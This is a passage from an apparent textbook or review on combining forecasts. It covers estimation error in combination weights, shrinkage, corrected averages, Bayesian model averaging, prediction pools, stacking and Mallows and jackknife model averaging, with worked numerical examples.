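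Estimating one weight from $T$ past errors increases the error variance by a proportion of roughly $1/T$. Estimating weights for $N$ forecasts increases it by about $(N-1)/T$, or 12 percent for thirteen forecasts and 100 observations.

Simulations by Claeskens and colleagues agree closely with this. Each simulated series depends on its own last two values, with coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. One forecast uses the last value and the other uses the value before it. The coefficients are known, so any loss comes from the weights. Each of the million simulation runs estimates the weights from 30 observations (28 pairs of errors).

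| $\phi_1$, $\phi_2$ | Ratio of the two error variances | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5, −0.7 | 1.3 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.3 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

The last three columns are error variances. In the first two rows, where the true optimal weights are equal, estimating the weights raises the variance by 3 to 4 percent, and the approximation gives 1/28, or 3.6 percent. In the last row, where one forecast is much better, the estimated weights cut the variance by 16 percent.

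Inverse-error weights lose almost nothing in the first two rows and gain almost as much as the estimated optimal weights in the last row. This supports Smith and Wallis's recommendation to ignore the covariances between forecast errors when estimating weights. In the first row, the variance term due to noise in the weights is 0.003 for inverse-error weights and 0.038 for estimated optimal weights.

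Estimation error is only part of the explanation. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds structural breaks, which can make a well-estimated weight wrong for the next period. This happens in the worked example, where the forecaster took weights from four periods of one trend and applied them to a reversal.

### When estimating the weights should pay

The two costs above can be set equal and solved for the sample size. If $v$ is the ratio of the larger error variance to the smaller and $\rho$ is the correlation of the errors, estimated weights overtake equal weights at roughly

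$$T \approx \frac{4v(1-\rho^2)}{(v-1)^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is 330 observations if the weaker forecast has a 10 percent larger error variance, and 18 if it is 50 percent larger. For the third row of the simulation table, the formula gives 27, and the simulation, which used 28 pairs of errors, produced a tie. Higher correlation lowers the threshold, but the gain may then depend on a negative weight and on the correlation remaining stable.

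For the two return forecasts with added variances of 1 and 2, the formula gives 1,208 months, so it would take about a century of monthly data for estimated weights to beat averaging, even though one forecast adds twice as much error variance as the other. Estimation makes more sense with a long, stable sample, two or three forecasts and a clear difference in their accuracy. These conditions are more common with electricity demand than with returns.

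Tests will often fail to show whether estimated weights beat equal ones. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on simulated series for which the optimal weight was 0.25, using half of each sample for fitting and half for evaluation. At every sample size below 1,000, the test detected the difference less than half the time. They attribute this to the usual practice of fitting the models first and then the weights, because the usual test statistic then does not follow the normal distribution used to set its critical values.

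They propose estimating the models and the weights together in one step, which they say removes the puzzle whenever it is feasible. The one-step combination beat equal weights in forecasting the whole distribution of S&P 500 returns. Their claim seems right for large samples, but in small ones joint estimation suffers from the estimation error in all its coefficients at once, as Huang and Lee's regression on twelve predictors did. Low power also cannot explain the cases where estimated weights lose badly, such as the ninefold error on inflation in the European survey data.

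Another approach is to learn the rule from simulations instead of from the one short series. Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026), in *The Simulacrum*, trained a neural network on artificial series that were weighted averages of two standard model types. On real data, its forecasts were competitive with equal weights and sometimes better.

### Shrinking toward equal weights

A forecaster does not have to choose between equal and estimated weights. Shrinkage uses a blend:

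$$w_i^{\lambda} = \frac{\lambda}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat w_i.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the weights are equal, and at $\lambda = 0$ they are the estimated ones. For two forecasts and an unbiased, independent weight estimate, the best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{var}(\hat w)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat w) + (w^*-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

At the break-even sample size, $\lambda$ is one half, and the blend has half the excess variance of either extreme. With 240 months of data on the two return forecasts above, $\lambda$ is 0.83, so the blend stays close to the average. But the formula contains $w^*$, which the forecaster doesn't know, so $\lambda$ must itself be estimated.

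Feng and colleagues do this in two stages. They estimate optimal weights on a training sample, then choose $\lambda$ on a later validation sample. Their matrix formula amounts to treating the equal-weight combination and the estimated combination as two forecasts and finding the optimal weight between them. If $e_E$ and $e_O$ are the errors of the two combinations in the validation sample,

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum e_O(e_O - e_E)}{\sum (e_O-e_E)^2},$$

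which they cut off at 0 and 1. If the error covariances were known and never changed, the answer would be zero, so a high $\lambda$ is a sign of noisy weights or changing covariances.

They applied the method to thirteen predictors of the US equity premium, testing on 2007 to 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, $\lambda$ was above 0.9 about two thirds of the time, and for three months ahead, 85 percent of the time. It fell at longer horizons. The ranking of methods changed too:

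- At one month, shrinkage beat both of the combinations it blends.
- At three and six months, no method dominated, though inverse-error weights with $\delta = 0.9$ usually did best.
- At twelve and 24 months, optimal weights estimated on recent data were among the strongest methods.

Feng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how closely the error covariance matrix meets their "Golden Criterion" of equal row sums. When the row sums are equal, the vector of ones is an eigenvector, so multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it. They measure how closely real data meet the criterion by comparing the average row sum with the largest eigenvalue. The two were nearly equal at horizons up to six months but diverged at 12 and 24 months, where some covariances were negative.

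Two things weaken this evidence. The $\lambda$ values come from a split with six months of training data, too few to determine thirteen weights, so heavy shrinkage was to be expected. The 24-month results are based on only about six non-overlapping periods.

The eigenvalue check is also easy to pass when returns are noisy. For the two return forecasts above, the average row sum (201.500) nearly equals the largest eigenvalue (201.501), although the optimal weights are two thirds and one third. A close match therefore means that the proportional loss from equal weights is small (0.08 percent here), which is nearly always true of monthly returns.

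### The airline forecasts and the corrected average

Bates and Granger's 1969 paper included a small example that also shows the limits of weighting. The example has two forecasts of airline passenger miles for each month of 1953, one from exponential smoothing and one from the Box–Jenkins method, which models a series from its own past values and errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the errors and adds the last column, which is explained below.

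| Month | Box–Jenkins | Exponential smoothing | Average of the two | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | −3 | 1 | −1 | −2.375 |
| February | −10 | 6 | −2 | −1.5 |
| March | 24 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| April | 22 | 18 | 20 | 9.5 |
| May | −9 | 3 | −3 | −13 |
| June | −22 | −17 | −19.5 | −18 |
| July | 10 | −24 | −7 | 2.75 |
| August | 2 | −16 | −7 | −3.5 |
| September | −11 | −12 | −11.5 | −8 |
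| October | −10 | −9 | −9.5 | −3.75 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 | −7.25 |
| December | −7 | −13 | −10 | −4 |
| Mean squared error | 188 | 196 | 150 | 103 |

Averaging the two forecasts gives a mean squared error of 149.98, which is 20 percent below that of the better forecast. The best fixed weight in hindsight, 0.475 on exponential smoothing, lowers the error only to 149.87.

The errors of the average do have a pattern, though. From June to December they are all negative, and their correlation with the previous month's error is about 0.54. Liu and Vasnev therefore add half of the last combined error to the next combined forecast:

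$$\hat y^{\text{corr}}_{T+1} = \hat y^{c}_{T+1} + 0.5\,e^{c}_{T}.$$

The average was 21 too low in March and 20 too low in April. Adding half of March's error to the April forecast would have left it only 9.5 too low. The correction makes three months worse, especially May, but it cuts the mean squared error by another 31 percent. Twelve months is little data for judging the correction, and the autocorrelation that motivates it comes from the same twelve months.

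If the errors have mean zero and first-order autocorrelation $r$, adding back a fraction $\gamma$ of the last error multiplies the error variance by $1+\gamma^2-2\gamma r$. The correction therefore helps only if $r$ is above $\gamma/2$, or 0.25 when $\gamma = 0.5$.

The survey evidence is more extensive. Liu and Vasnev corrected the average forecast in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1969 to 2025 (from 1981 for inflation) and excluding the pandemic years 2020 to 2022. The table gives the root mean squared error relative to that of the uncorrected average, for the best correction factor between 0.1 and 1.

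| Variable | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead | Four quarters ahead | One quarter ahead, survey's estimate of the current quarter | One quarter ahead, last published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GDP | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

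Lowering root mean squared error to 0.85 times its original value cuts squared error by 28 percent, and the best factor one quarter ahead was 0.5 for every variable except inflation. But the first three columns use the error for the quarter of the survey, and the official figure for that quarter comes out only afterwards. The last two columns show what a forecaster could have done at the time. Using the survey's estimate of the current quarter preserves some of the gain for unemployment and none for the other variables. Using the last published outcome removes nearly all of the gain.

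The correction also makes forecasts worse after shocks and when errors become less persistent. With the pandemic years included, a factor of 0.5 raised the error for unemployment by 16 percent, because it carried each very large error into the next forecast. In simulations where the persistence of both forecasts' errors fell sharply halfway through, the fixed factor raised the squared error after the change by 11 percent, and a factor re-estimated from all past data raised it by 21 percent.

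Liu and Vasnev also tested whether correction resolves the puzzle, using six forecasters of unemployment. Without correction, the estimated optimal weights gave a squared error 3 percent higher than the plain average did. After correction by half the last error, the squared error was 41 percent below that of the uncorrected average with optimal weights and 49 percent below it with equal weights. Equal weights were still more accurate, although these gains appear to depend on the same early knowledge of the outcome.

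Someone forecasting monthly returns knows the last error immediately. Most of that error is the last return, so adding half the error to the next forecast amounts to adding a one-month momentum signal. This would improve the forecast only if the errors had an autocorrelation above 0.25, far more than forecasters normally find in returns.

### Simple weights on the worked data

The table compares the rules on the eight-period example. The inverse-error weights start at one half each because there are no errors yet, and the discounted version uses $\delta = 0.5$ because the sample is so short. The estimated weights start only in period 5.

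| Rule | Squared error, periods 1 to 8 | Squared error, periods 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 14.75 | 13.00 |
| Outside predictor alone | 8.00 | 4.00 |
| Leader so far | 17.00 | 15.25 |
| Equal weights | 8.44 | 5.75 |
| Equal weights, corrected by half the last error | 11.28 | 6.19 |
| Inverse-error weights | 11.34 | 8.86 |
| Inverse-error weights, discounted | 12.58 | 10.17 |
| Estimated optimal weights | – | 39.13 |
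| Estimated optimal weights, shrunk halfway to equal | – | 18.59 |

Choosing whichever forecast has done better so far gives worse results than using either one throughout. The error from equal weights is within 0.44 of the outside predictor's, and the forecaster could not have known to choose that predictor. In period 5, the equal-weight forecast is 0.25, with a squared error of 5.06, compared with 12.25 for momentum.

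The rules that adjust to past errors do worse the faster they adjust. The inverse-error weight on momentum is 0.70 going into the reversal and 0.26 after it. With discounting, it falls from 0.77 to 0.13, so the forecaster puts more weight on momentum when it fails and less when it works again. The correction hurts because the combined errors mostly alternate in sign, with an autocorrelation of about −0.09. Shrinking the estimated weights halfway toward equal weights cuts their loss by more than half, but the result is still worse than momentum alone because the weight on momentum in period 5 remains 1.25.

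## Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's forecast by the posterior probability that the model is the right one. This probability combines the data with a prior, the forecaster's belief before seeing the data. The weights always lie between 0 and 1, and they depend on how well each model did individually, so they ignore the correlation between the models' errors. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues argue that the method corrects the overconfidence of analysts who ignore the chance that they picked the wrong model.

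### From a list of models to a forecast

The usual list of models has one for each subset of the predictors. With momentum and one interest rate there are four models: neither predictor (which forecasts the historical mean), momentum alone, the rate alone, and both. With momentum and twelve external predictors there are $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. A forecaster who is sure that momentum belongs can include it in every model, which halves the list.

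Each model then needs a prior probability. With thirteen predictors, equal probabilities imply an expected model size of 6.5, which is a fairly strong belief that about half the predictors matter. An alternative in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* gives every model size the same probability and divides it equally among the models of that size. This raises the prior probability that no predictor matters from 1 in 8,192 to 1 in 14.

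The data enter through the marginal likelihood, which is the probability density that a model gives to the observed outcomes, averaged over the prior for its coefficients $\theta_j$:

$$p(y \mid M_j) = \int p(y \mid \theta_j, M_j)\,p(\theta_j \mid M_j)\,d\theta_j.$$

An extra coefficient brings in many values that fit badly, and these pull the average down unless the good values fit much better. The marginal likelihood also equals the product of the densities that the model gave to each outcome one period ahead, so it is a record of past forecasts. Multiplying it by the prior probability and rescaling gives the posterior probability:

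$$P(M_j \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid M_j)\,P(M_j)}{\sum_i p(y \mid M_i)\,P(M_i)}.$$

Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, note that the integral rarely has a closed form. Linear regression with normal errors is an exception if the forecaster uses the g-prior, which Arnold Zellner proposed in 1986. The intercept and error variance $\sigma^2$ appear in every model and can have vague priors, because any arbitrary constant cancels. The slopes $\beta_j$ differ between models and need a proper prior:

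$$\beta_j \sim N\!\left(0,\; g\,\sigma^2 (Z_j'Z_j)^{-1}\right),$$

where $Z_j$ holds the model's predictors with their means subtracted. The matrix $\sigma^2(Z_j'Z_j)^{-1}$ is the sampling covariance of the least-squares slopes, so the prior has the same shape, with variances $g$ times as large. The fitted slopes come out at $g/(1+g)$ times their least-squares values. With $n$ observations, $k_j$ predictors and an in-sample fit of $R_j^2$, the marginal likelihood relative to that of the model with no predictors is

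$$(1+g)^{(n-1-k_j)/2}\,\left[1+g(1-R_j^2)\right]^{-(n-1)/2}.$$

A common choice is $g = n$, which gives the prior about as much information as one observation. It also leads to almost the same weights as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a formula that needs no explicit prior on the slopes. For regressions on the same data, the BIC weight of a model is proportional to

$$n^{-k_j/2}\,(1-R_j^2)^{-n/2}.$$

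Suppose that over 240 months, momentum alone has an $R^2$ of 3 percent, an interest rate alone has 2 percent, and both together have 4.5 percent. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior probabilities are as follows.

| Model | $R^2$ | $g = 240$ | BIC | $g = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.659 |
| Momentum | 0.030 | 0.472 | 0.474 | 0.251 |
| Interest rate | 0.020 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
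| Both | 0.045 | 0.194 | 0.198 | 0.016 |

A predictor's posterior inclusion probability is the total probability of the models that contain it. At $g = 240$ it is 0.67 for momentum and 0.33 for the interest rate. Since a predictor's slope is zero in models that leave it out, the averaged slope on momentum is about two thirds of the fitted slope.

The last step averages the forecasts. If model $j$ has posterior probability $p_j$ and predicts a mean $\mu_j$ with variance $s_j^2$, the combined forecast is $\bar\mu = \sum_j p_j\mu_j$, and its predictive variance is

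$$\sum_j p_j s_j^2 + \sum_j p_j(\mu_j - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The second term measures how much the models disagree. Selecting one model leaves it out.

A computer can score all 8,192 models, but a hundred predictors give about $10^{30}$ models, which is too many to score. The standard solution is a random walk over the models, usually called MC³. At each step, the algorithm proposes adding or dropping one randomly chosen predictor. It accepts the move if the new model has a higher posterior probability than the current one, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the new model's posterior probability divided by the current model's. In the table at $g = 240$, the algorithm accepts a proposed move from momentum alone to both predictors with probability 0.194/0.472, or 0.41. Over a long run, the share of steps spent at each model approaches its posterior probability.

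Correlated predictors can slow the walk down. To replace one interest rate with a similar one, the walk has to pass through a model with both rates or neither, and those models may both be improbable. A "swap" move helps by exchanging an included predictor for an excluded one in a single step.

### The worked example

The two forecasts in the worked data come ready-made, so there are no coefficients to integrate over. If the errors are normal with a variance of 1, each model's marginal likelihood is proportional to the exponential of minus half its total squared error. With equal priors and past squared errors summing to $S_1$ for momentum and $S_2$ for the outside predictor, the weight on momentum is

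$$w = \frac{e^{-S_1/2}}{e^{-S_1/2}+e^{-S_2/2}}.$$

Before period 5 the sums are 1.75 and 4.00, which gives momentum a weight of 0.755 and a combined forecast of 0.89. The outcome is −2, for a squared error of 8.34. The predictive variance is 2.16, of which 1.16 comes from the disagreement between the two models. The outcome is therefore about 2 standard deviations from the combined forecast, compared with 3.5 for momentum alone, so the average better indicates how large the error could be even though its forecast is poor.

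After period 5, the sums of squared errors are 14.00 for momentum and 5.00 for the outside predictor, and the weight on momentum drops to 0.011. Momentum is more accurate in each of the next three periods, but its weight rises only to 0.023 by period 8. Its sum grows by 0.75 less per period than the outside predictor's, so the 9.00 gap would take twelve such periods to close. The averaged forecast has a total squared error of 13.71 over the eight periods and 11.22 over the last four. That is better than momentum alone (14.75 and 13.00) but much worse than equal weights (8.44 and 5.75).

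The results depend heavily on the assumed error variance. If it is 4 instead of 1, the weight on momentum is 0.570 before the reversal and 0.245 after it, and the total loss falls to 10.00. However, the first four periods would not have suggested a variance that large. Expert tracking uses the same exponential formula, but the forecaster sets the learning rate directly.

### Sensitivity to the priors

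The last column of the table of posterior probabilities uses the same data as the others but a vaguer prior on the slopes, which cuts the inclusion probability of momentum from 0.67 to 0.27. The slopes within each model hardly change, since $g/(1+g)$ is close to 1 in both cases. The drop in inclusion probability may surprise forecasters used to ordinary Bayesian estimation, where a vague prior is the cautious choice.

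*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example of how the width of a prior affects a model's posterior probability. If a coefficient probably lies between −1 and 1, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is practically flat over that range, and so is one with a standard deviation of 100 or 1,000. Moving from 10 to 100 or 1,000 leaves the estimate the same but lowers the model's posterior probability by a factor of roughly 10 or 100, because a wider prior has a lower density near the values that fit, and this density multiplies the marginal likelihood. More data sharpen the estimate without changing the prior's density there, so the factor is as large with 10,000 observations as with 100, although stronger evidence can outweigh it.

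One remedy is to put a prior on $g$ and update it with the data. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reports on three economic data sets in which the data favoured values of $g$ between 15 and 50. A standard rule, which sets $g$ to the larger of $n$ and the squared number of predictors, would have given 1,681, 4,489 and 1,190 for these data sets. A large fixed $g$ also exaggerates small differences in fit. In studies of economic growth, successive revisions of the same international income data changed the inclusion probabilities substantially, and a prior on $g$ greatly reduced this instability.

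Another remedy, proposed in *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (2012), is to choose the width of the coefficient prior for the shrinkage it gives, then adjust the prior model probabilities to offset the width's side effect on the model weights. The adjustment multiplies each model's prior probability by the width once for every coefficient in the model. For a forecaster with a handful of predictors, the simplest check is to recompute the weights for several values of $g$. If the weight on momentum moves as much as it does in the table, the data are not enough to determine it.

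### Near-duplicate predictors and dilution

Equal prior probabilities for models give more weight to ideas that are represented by more predictors. With one interest rate on the list, half the models contain a rate. With two near-identical rates, three quarters do, and with ten, 99.9 percent do. This is one side of what Edward George called dilution, in which similar models divide the probability of a single idea among themselves but together receive too much prior weight.

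The data do not correct this. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues prove in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) that under the g-prior, a model with one copy of a predictor has essentially the same marginal likelihood as a model with several. Independent priors on the slopes are worse in this respect, because the marginal likelihood then depends on the number of copies. Suppose that including a rate halves the marginal likelihood. With one rate on the list, the posterior probability that rates matter is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. With two copies, three models have a relative marginal likelihood of 0.5 and one has 1, so the probability rises to 1.5/2.5, or 0.60, even though the second copy adds no information.

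Individual inclusion probabilities can also mislead by understating the evidence for correlated predictors. In the two-copy case, each rate has an inclusion probability of only 0.40, so a forecaster who keeps only predictors above 0.50 drops both, even though the probability that at least one belongs is 0.60. For correlated predictors, the relevant measure is the probability that at least one belongs.

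Dilution priors deal with the problem by giving less prior probability to models that resemble others. *Dilution priors* (George, 2010) proposes three ways to construct them, based on neighbourhoods of models, the collinearity of the predictors, and the distances between models. For a short list of predictors, the forecaster can do this by hand. Giving "no rate" a prior probability of one half and splitting the other half among the three models with rates brings the posterior back to 0.33. The prior that treats all model sizes as equally likely helps only partly. If the list contains only ten near-identical rates, it gives a prior probability of 91 percent to including at least one rate, instead of 99.9 percent.

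*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) advises against averaging long lists of weak subset regressions and recommends a single larger model that contains them as special cases. That seems sensible for twelve overlapping macroeconomic predictors, but it is less practical when some forecasts come from surveys or from models with no common form.

### When none of the models is right

As the data grow, the posterior probability of a single model tends to 1 under most standard priors. That model is the true one if it is among the candidates, and otherwise the one whose predictive distribution is closest to the truth on average.

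In an example from Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidate models are normal with means 1 to 8 and the same variance. The best candidate has mean 3 and the next best has mean 4. Each observation adds 0.1, on average, to the log odds of the first against the second. After 1,000 observations the expected log odds are 100, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the model with mean 3 has practically all the weight. The forecast is then permanently 0.4 too low, although a mixture with weights of 0.6 on the model with mean 3 and 0.4 on the model with mean 4 would have exactly the right mean.

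The posterior probabilities are the probabilities that each model on the list generated all the data, assuming that one of them did. They do not measure how useful a model would be in a combination, and a model with a small but steady advantage eventually receives nearly all the posterior probability.

With monthly returns this takes a long time, and the weights are erratic in the meantime. Suppose again that the unpredictable part of the return has a variance of 100 and that two forecasts add independent errors with variances of 1 and 2. The better forecast gains on average about 0.005 in log odds per month, or 1.2 over twenty years, but the standard deviation of the twenty-year total is 2.7. The better forecast gets a weight of 0.18 if the total is one standard deviation below its average and 0.98 if it is one above, while the optimal weight is two thirds.

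Concentrating the weight on one model harms the forecast when the relations between the variables change. Bayes' rule, as used here, assumes that one model has been right all along, so an observation from thirty years ago counts as much as last month's. If the momentum model has built up log odds of 10 over a hundred periods and the external predictor then becomes the better model by the same margin, the weights take another hundred periods to return to one half each. Dynamic model averaging, a filtering method, shortens this delay by discounting old evidence.

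*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* offers a reasonable defense of the method. It favors interpreting the prior as a belief about which models are useful proxies, and cites several studies in which the average predicted better than the single most probable model. These comparisons support averaging models rather than selecting one, but they are less informative about whether posterior probabilities are the best weights.

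### Prediction pools and stacking

A prediction pool drops the assumption that one model is right. It is a weighted average of the models' predictive densities, and the forecaster picks the weights that would have given the average the best past log score. The log score is the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. If $p_{i,t}$ is the density that model $i$ gave to the outcome in period $t$, the weights solve

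$$\max_w \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{i} w_i\,p_{i,t}, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Bayesian model averaging compares the models' separate totals of $\log p_{i,t}$, whereas the pool's criterion scores the mixture. The pool can therefore give weight to a weak model that does well where a strong one fails. With two models, the weaker one gets a positive weight whenever the ratio of its density to the stronger model's averages more than 1 over past outcomes.

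Geweke and Amisano, in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, describe a good model that gives outcomes of 3 or less a probability below 0.001, though they occur about 5 percent of the time. A second model covers those outcomes but is worse overall. At the expected log scores for 100 observations, the second model's posterior probability is about $2 \times 10^{-17}$. Yet its best weight in a pool is 0.092, and the pool raises the expected log score from −269.1 for the first model alone to −230.3, compared with −225.3 for the true distribution.

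They also compared three models of seven US economic series, including output, inflation and the federal funds rate, over 179 quarters. The models were a structural model derived from economic theory, a vector autoregression (which regresses each series on past values of all seven), and a factor model that summarises many series in a few common factors. The table gives the average log score per quarter for forecasts one quarter ahead.

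| Period | Structural model | Vector autoregression | Factor model | Equal-weight pool | Best pool in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–2010 | −6.19 | −6.29 | −6.11 | −5.80 | −5.80 |
| 1966–1984 | −7.36 | −8.02 | −7.12 | −6.85 | −6.82 |
| 1985–2007 | −4.76 | −4.48 | −4.81 | −4.49 | −4.39 |
| 2008–2010 | −8.92 | −8.95 | −9.06 | −8.66 | −8.65 |

From the early 1970s onward, Bayesian model averaging gave the factor model essentially all the weight. By the end of 1984, that model was about 68 log points ahead of the vector autoregression. The vector autoregression was then the best single model for 23 years, but it made up only 31 points, so the posterior weights never moved. This is an example in real data of the harm from concentrating the weight on one model. The equal-weight pool, which needed no estimation of weights, gave the outcomes a density about 35 percent higher per quarter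 than the factor model did. The best pool in hindsight was hardly better than the equal-weight pool, so these results support pooling much more strongly than they support estimating the weights.

The same holds for stock returns. *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) combines six models of daily S&P 500 returns, most of which differ in how they describe volatility, and scores them on 7,324 days from 1976 to 2005. The best single model led the next by 19 log points, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 million to one. A pool with weights re-estimated each day still beat that best model by nearly 50 log points. Three models had positive weights in the best pool, and removing the one with the smallest weight lowered the pool's score the most.

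The gain averages about 0.7 percent in density per day over 7,324 days. Equal weights on the three models did slightly better than the re-estimated weights, although a forecaster would have had to know which three to choose. A better density forecast for volatile days does not necessarily mean a smaller squared error for the return forecast.

Stacking is a method from statistics that closely resembles a prediction pool. For each observation, Yao and colleagues fit every model to the remaining data and record the density the model gives to the omitted observation. They then choose the weights that maximise the log score of the mixture. Leaving out single observations is unsafe for a momentum forecaster because the omitted outcome reappears in the momentum signals of later periods. Using forecasts made one period ahead from past data avoids this, and stacking then becomes a prediction pool.

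In their simulations with fifteen one-predictor regressions, stacking beat Bayesian model averaging and selection at nearly every sample size from 5 to 200 when the true model used all fifteen predictors. Adding copies of the model with mean 4 to the list of eight steadily worsened the Bayesian average but left stacking unchanged. Stacking does less well in small samples, and the leave-one-out scores were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

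Bayesian model averaging also has a limit that more data do not remove. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, points out that a mixture cannot reproduce a true distribution that was not formed by mixing. If momentum and an interest rate each contribute to next month's return, the true distribution has one peak, but mixing a distribution centred on the momentum forecast with one centred on the interest-rate forecast can give two peaks.

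On the worked data, the pool uses the same normal densities as before and starts with equal weights until the records differ.

| Rule | Weight on momentum, period 5 | Period 6 | Period 8 | Squared error, periods 1 to 8 | Squared error, periods 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian averaging, error variance 1 | 0.755 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 13.71 | 11.22 |
| Bayesian averaging, error variance 4 | 0.570 | 0.245 | 0.281 | 10.00 | 7.37 |
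| Prediction pool | 1.000 | 0.203 | 0.470 | 15.55 | 13.49 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 8.44 | 5.75 |

The pool does worse than Bayesian averaging here. Momentum had at least matched the outside predictor in each of the first four periods, so putting all the weight on momentum gave the best past log score, and the pool had no protection against the reversal. The pool recovers much faster afterwards, however, with its weight on momentum falling to 0.47 by period 8. Stacking the point forecasts by squared error amounts to the earlier regression with weights between 0 and 1, which had a loss of 14.91 over the last four periods.

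## Frequentist model averaging

Frequentist model averaging chooses the model weights that should give the lowest squared error on average over repeated samples, without a prior over models. The forecaster treats the coefficients as fixed unknown numbers and estimates the error each set of weights would produce. Fit to past data alone is a poor estimate of this error, because adding a predictor to a regression improves the fit even if the predictor is useless. The methods below differ mainly in how they correct for this.

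### How each method sets the weights

Let model $m$ be a least-squares regression with $k_m$ coefficients, counting the intercept, and let $\mathrm{RSS}_m$ be its residual sum of squares over $n$ observations. Smoothed AIC weights use the Akaike information criterion, which adds 2 per coefficient:

$$\mathrm{AIC}_m = n\ln(\mathrm{RSS}_m/n) + 2k_m, \qquad w_m = \frac{e^{-\mathrm{AIC}_m/2}}{\sum_j e^{-\mathrm{AIC}_j/2}}.$$

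BIC weights have the same form, with $\ln n$ in place of 2. Both score each model separately.

Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, scores the combination instead. If $f_{m,t}$ is model $m$'s fitted value in period $t$ and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance, the weights minimise the Mallows criterion,

$$C(w) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big(y_t - \sum_m w_m f_{m,t}\Big)^2 + 2\sigma^2\sum_m w_m k_m, \qquad w_m \ge 0,\quad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

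Each coefficient absorbs noise worth about $\sigma^2$. This makes the residual sum of squares too small by $\sigma^2$ and adds $\sigma^2$ to the squared error of the fitted values, so the correction is $2\sigma^2$ per coefficient. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit every model by least squares and keep the residuals.
2. Estimate $\sigma^2$ from the largest model.
3. Minimise the criterion by quadratic programming, a standard routine for problems of this form.
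4. Apply the weights to the models' forecasts of the next outcome.

Jackknife averaging replaces the penalty with a form of cross-validation. Hansen and Racine (2012), in *Jackknife Model Averaging*, compute each model's error in period $t$ using coefficients estimated from all the other periods. For least squares this needs no refitting, because the leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by $1-h_t$, where the leverage $h_t$ measures how unusual the predictor values were in that period. The weights minimise the sum of squares of the combined leave-one-out errors, so they are the Bates–Granger weights restricted to be non-negative.

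The jackknife is safer than the Mallows criterion when the error variance changes over time. The Mallows penalty is too small if large errors tend to come in periods with unusual predictor values. A volatility predictor is likely to cause this, because returns vary most when volatility is high. The jackknife compensates by scaling up the errors in those periods.

Graham Elliott, Antonio Gargano and Allan Timmermann proposed complete subset regression in 2013. The forecaster picks a subset size $\kappa$, fits every regression that uses exactly $\kappa$ of the $K$ predictors, and averages the forecasts equally:

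$$\hat y_{T+1} = \binom{K}{\kappa}^{-1}\sum_{m}\hat y^{(m)}_{T+1}.$$

With eight predictors and $\kappa = 2$, the method averages 28 regressions. At $\kappa = 1$ it averages the one-predictor regressions, and at $\kappa = K$ it is the joint regression. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the result is the joint regression with every slope multiplied by $\kappa/K$. The forecaster has to choose $\kappa$ but doesn't have to estimate any weights.

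### A nested example

Suppose momentum alone, with an intercept, has 2 coefficients and a residual sum of squares of 100. Adding three outside predictors gives 5 coefficients and a sum of 94. There are 100 observations and the error variance is 1. Let $w$ be the weight on the larger model. Because the larger model contains the smaller one, the combined residual sum of squares simplifies to $94 + 6(1-w)^2$. The penalty is $2[2(1-w)+5w] = 4+6w$, so

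$$C(w) = 98 + 6(1-w)^2 + 6w.$$

The minimum is at $w = 0.5$, where the criterion is 102.5. Each model alone scores 104, so Mallows's criterion gives no reason to select one over the other but does favour averaging them. In general, for two nested models,

$$w = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2(k_2-k_1)}{\mathrm{RSS}_1-\mathrm{RSS}_2} = 1 - \frac{1}{F},$$

where $F$ is the drop in the residual sum of squares per extra coefficient, divided by the error variance. Here $F = 2$. If $F$ is below 1, the weight is zero.

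Three useless predictors would reduce the residual sum of squares by 3 on average, so about 3 of the observed reduction of 6 seems to reflect real predictive power. Leaving the predictors out then adds 3 to the expected squared error through bias, and including them adds 3 through estimation noise. If the forecast that includes them gets weight $w$, the total added error is $3(1-w)^2 + 3w^2$, which has its minimum of 1.5 at $w = 1/2$.

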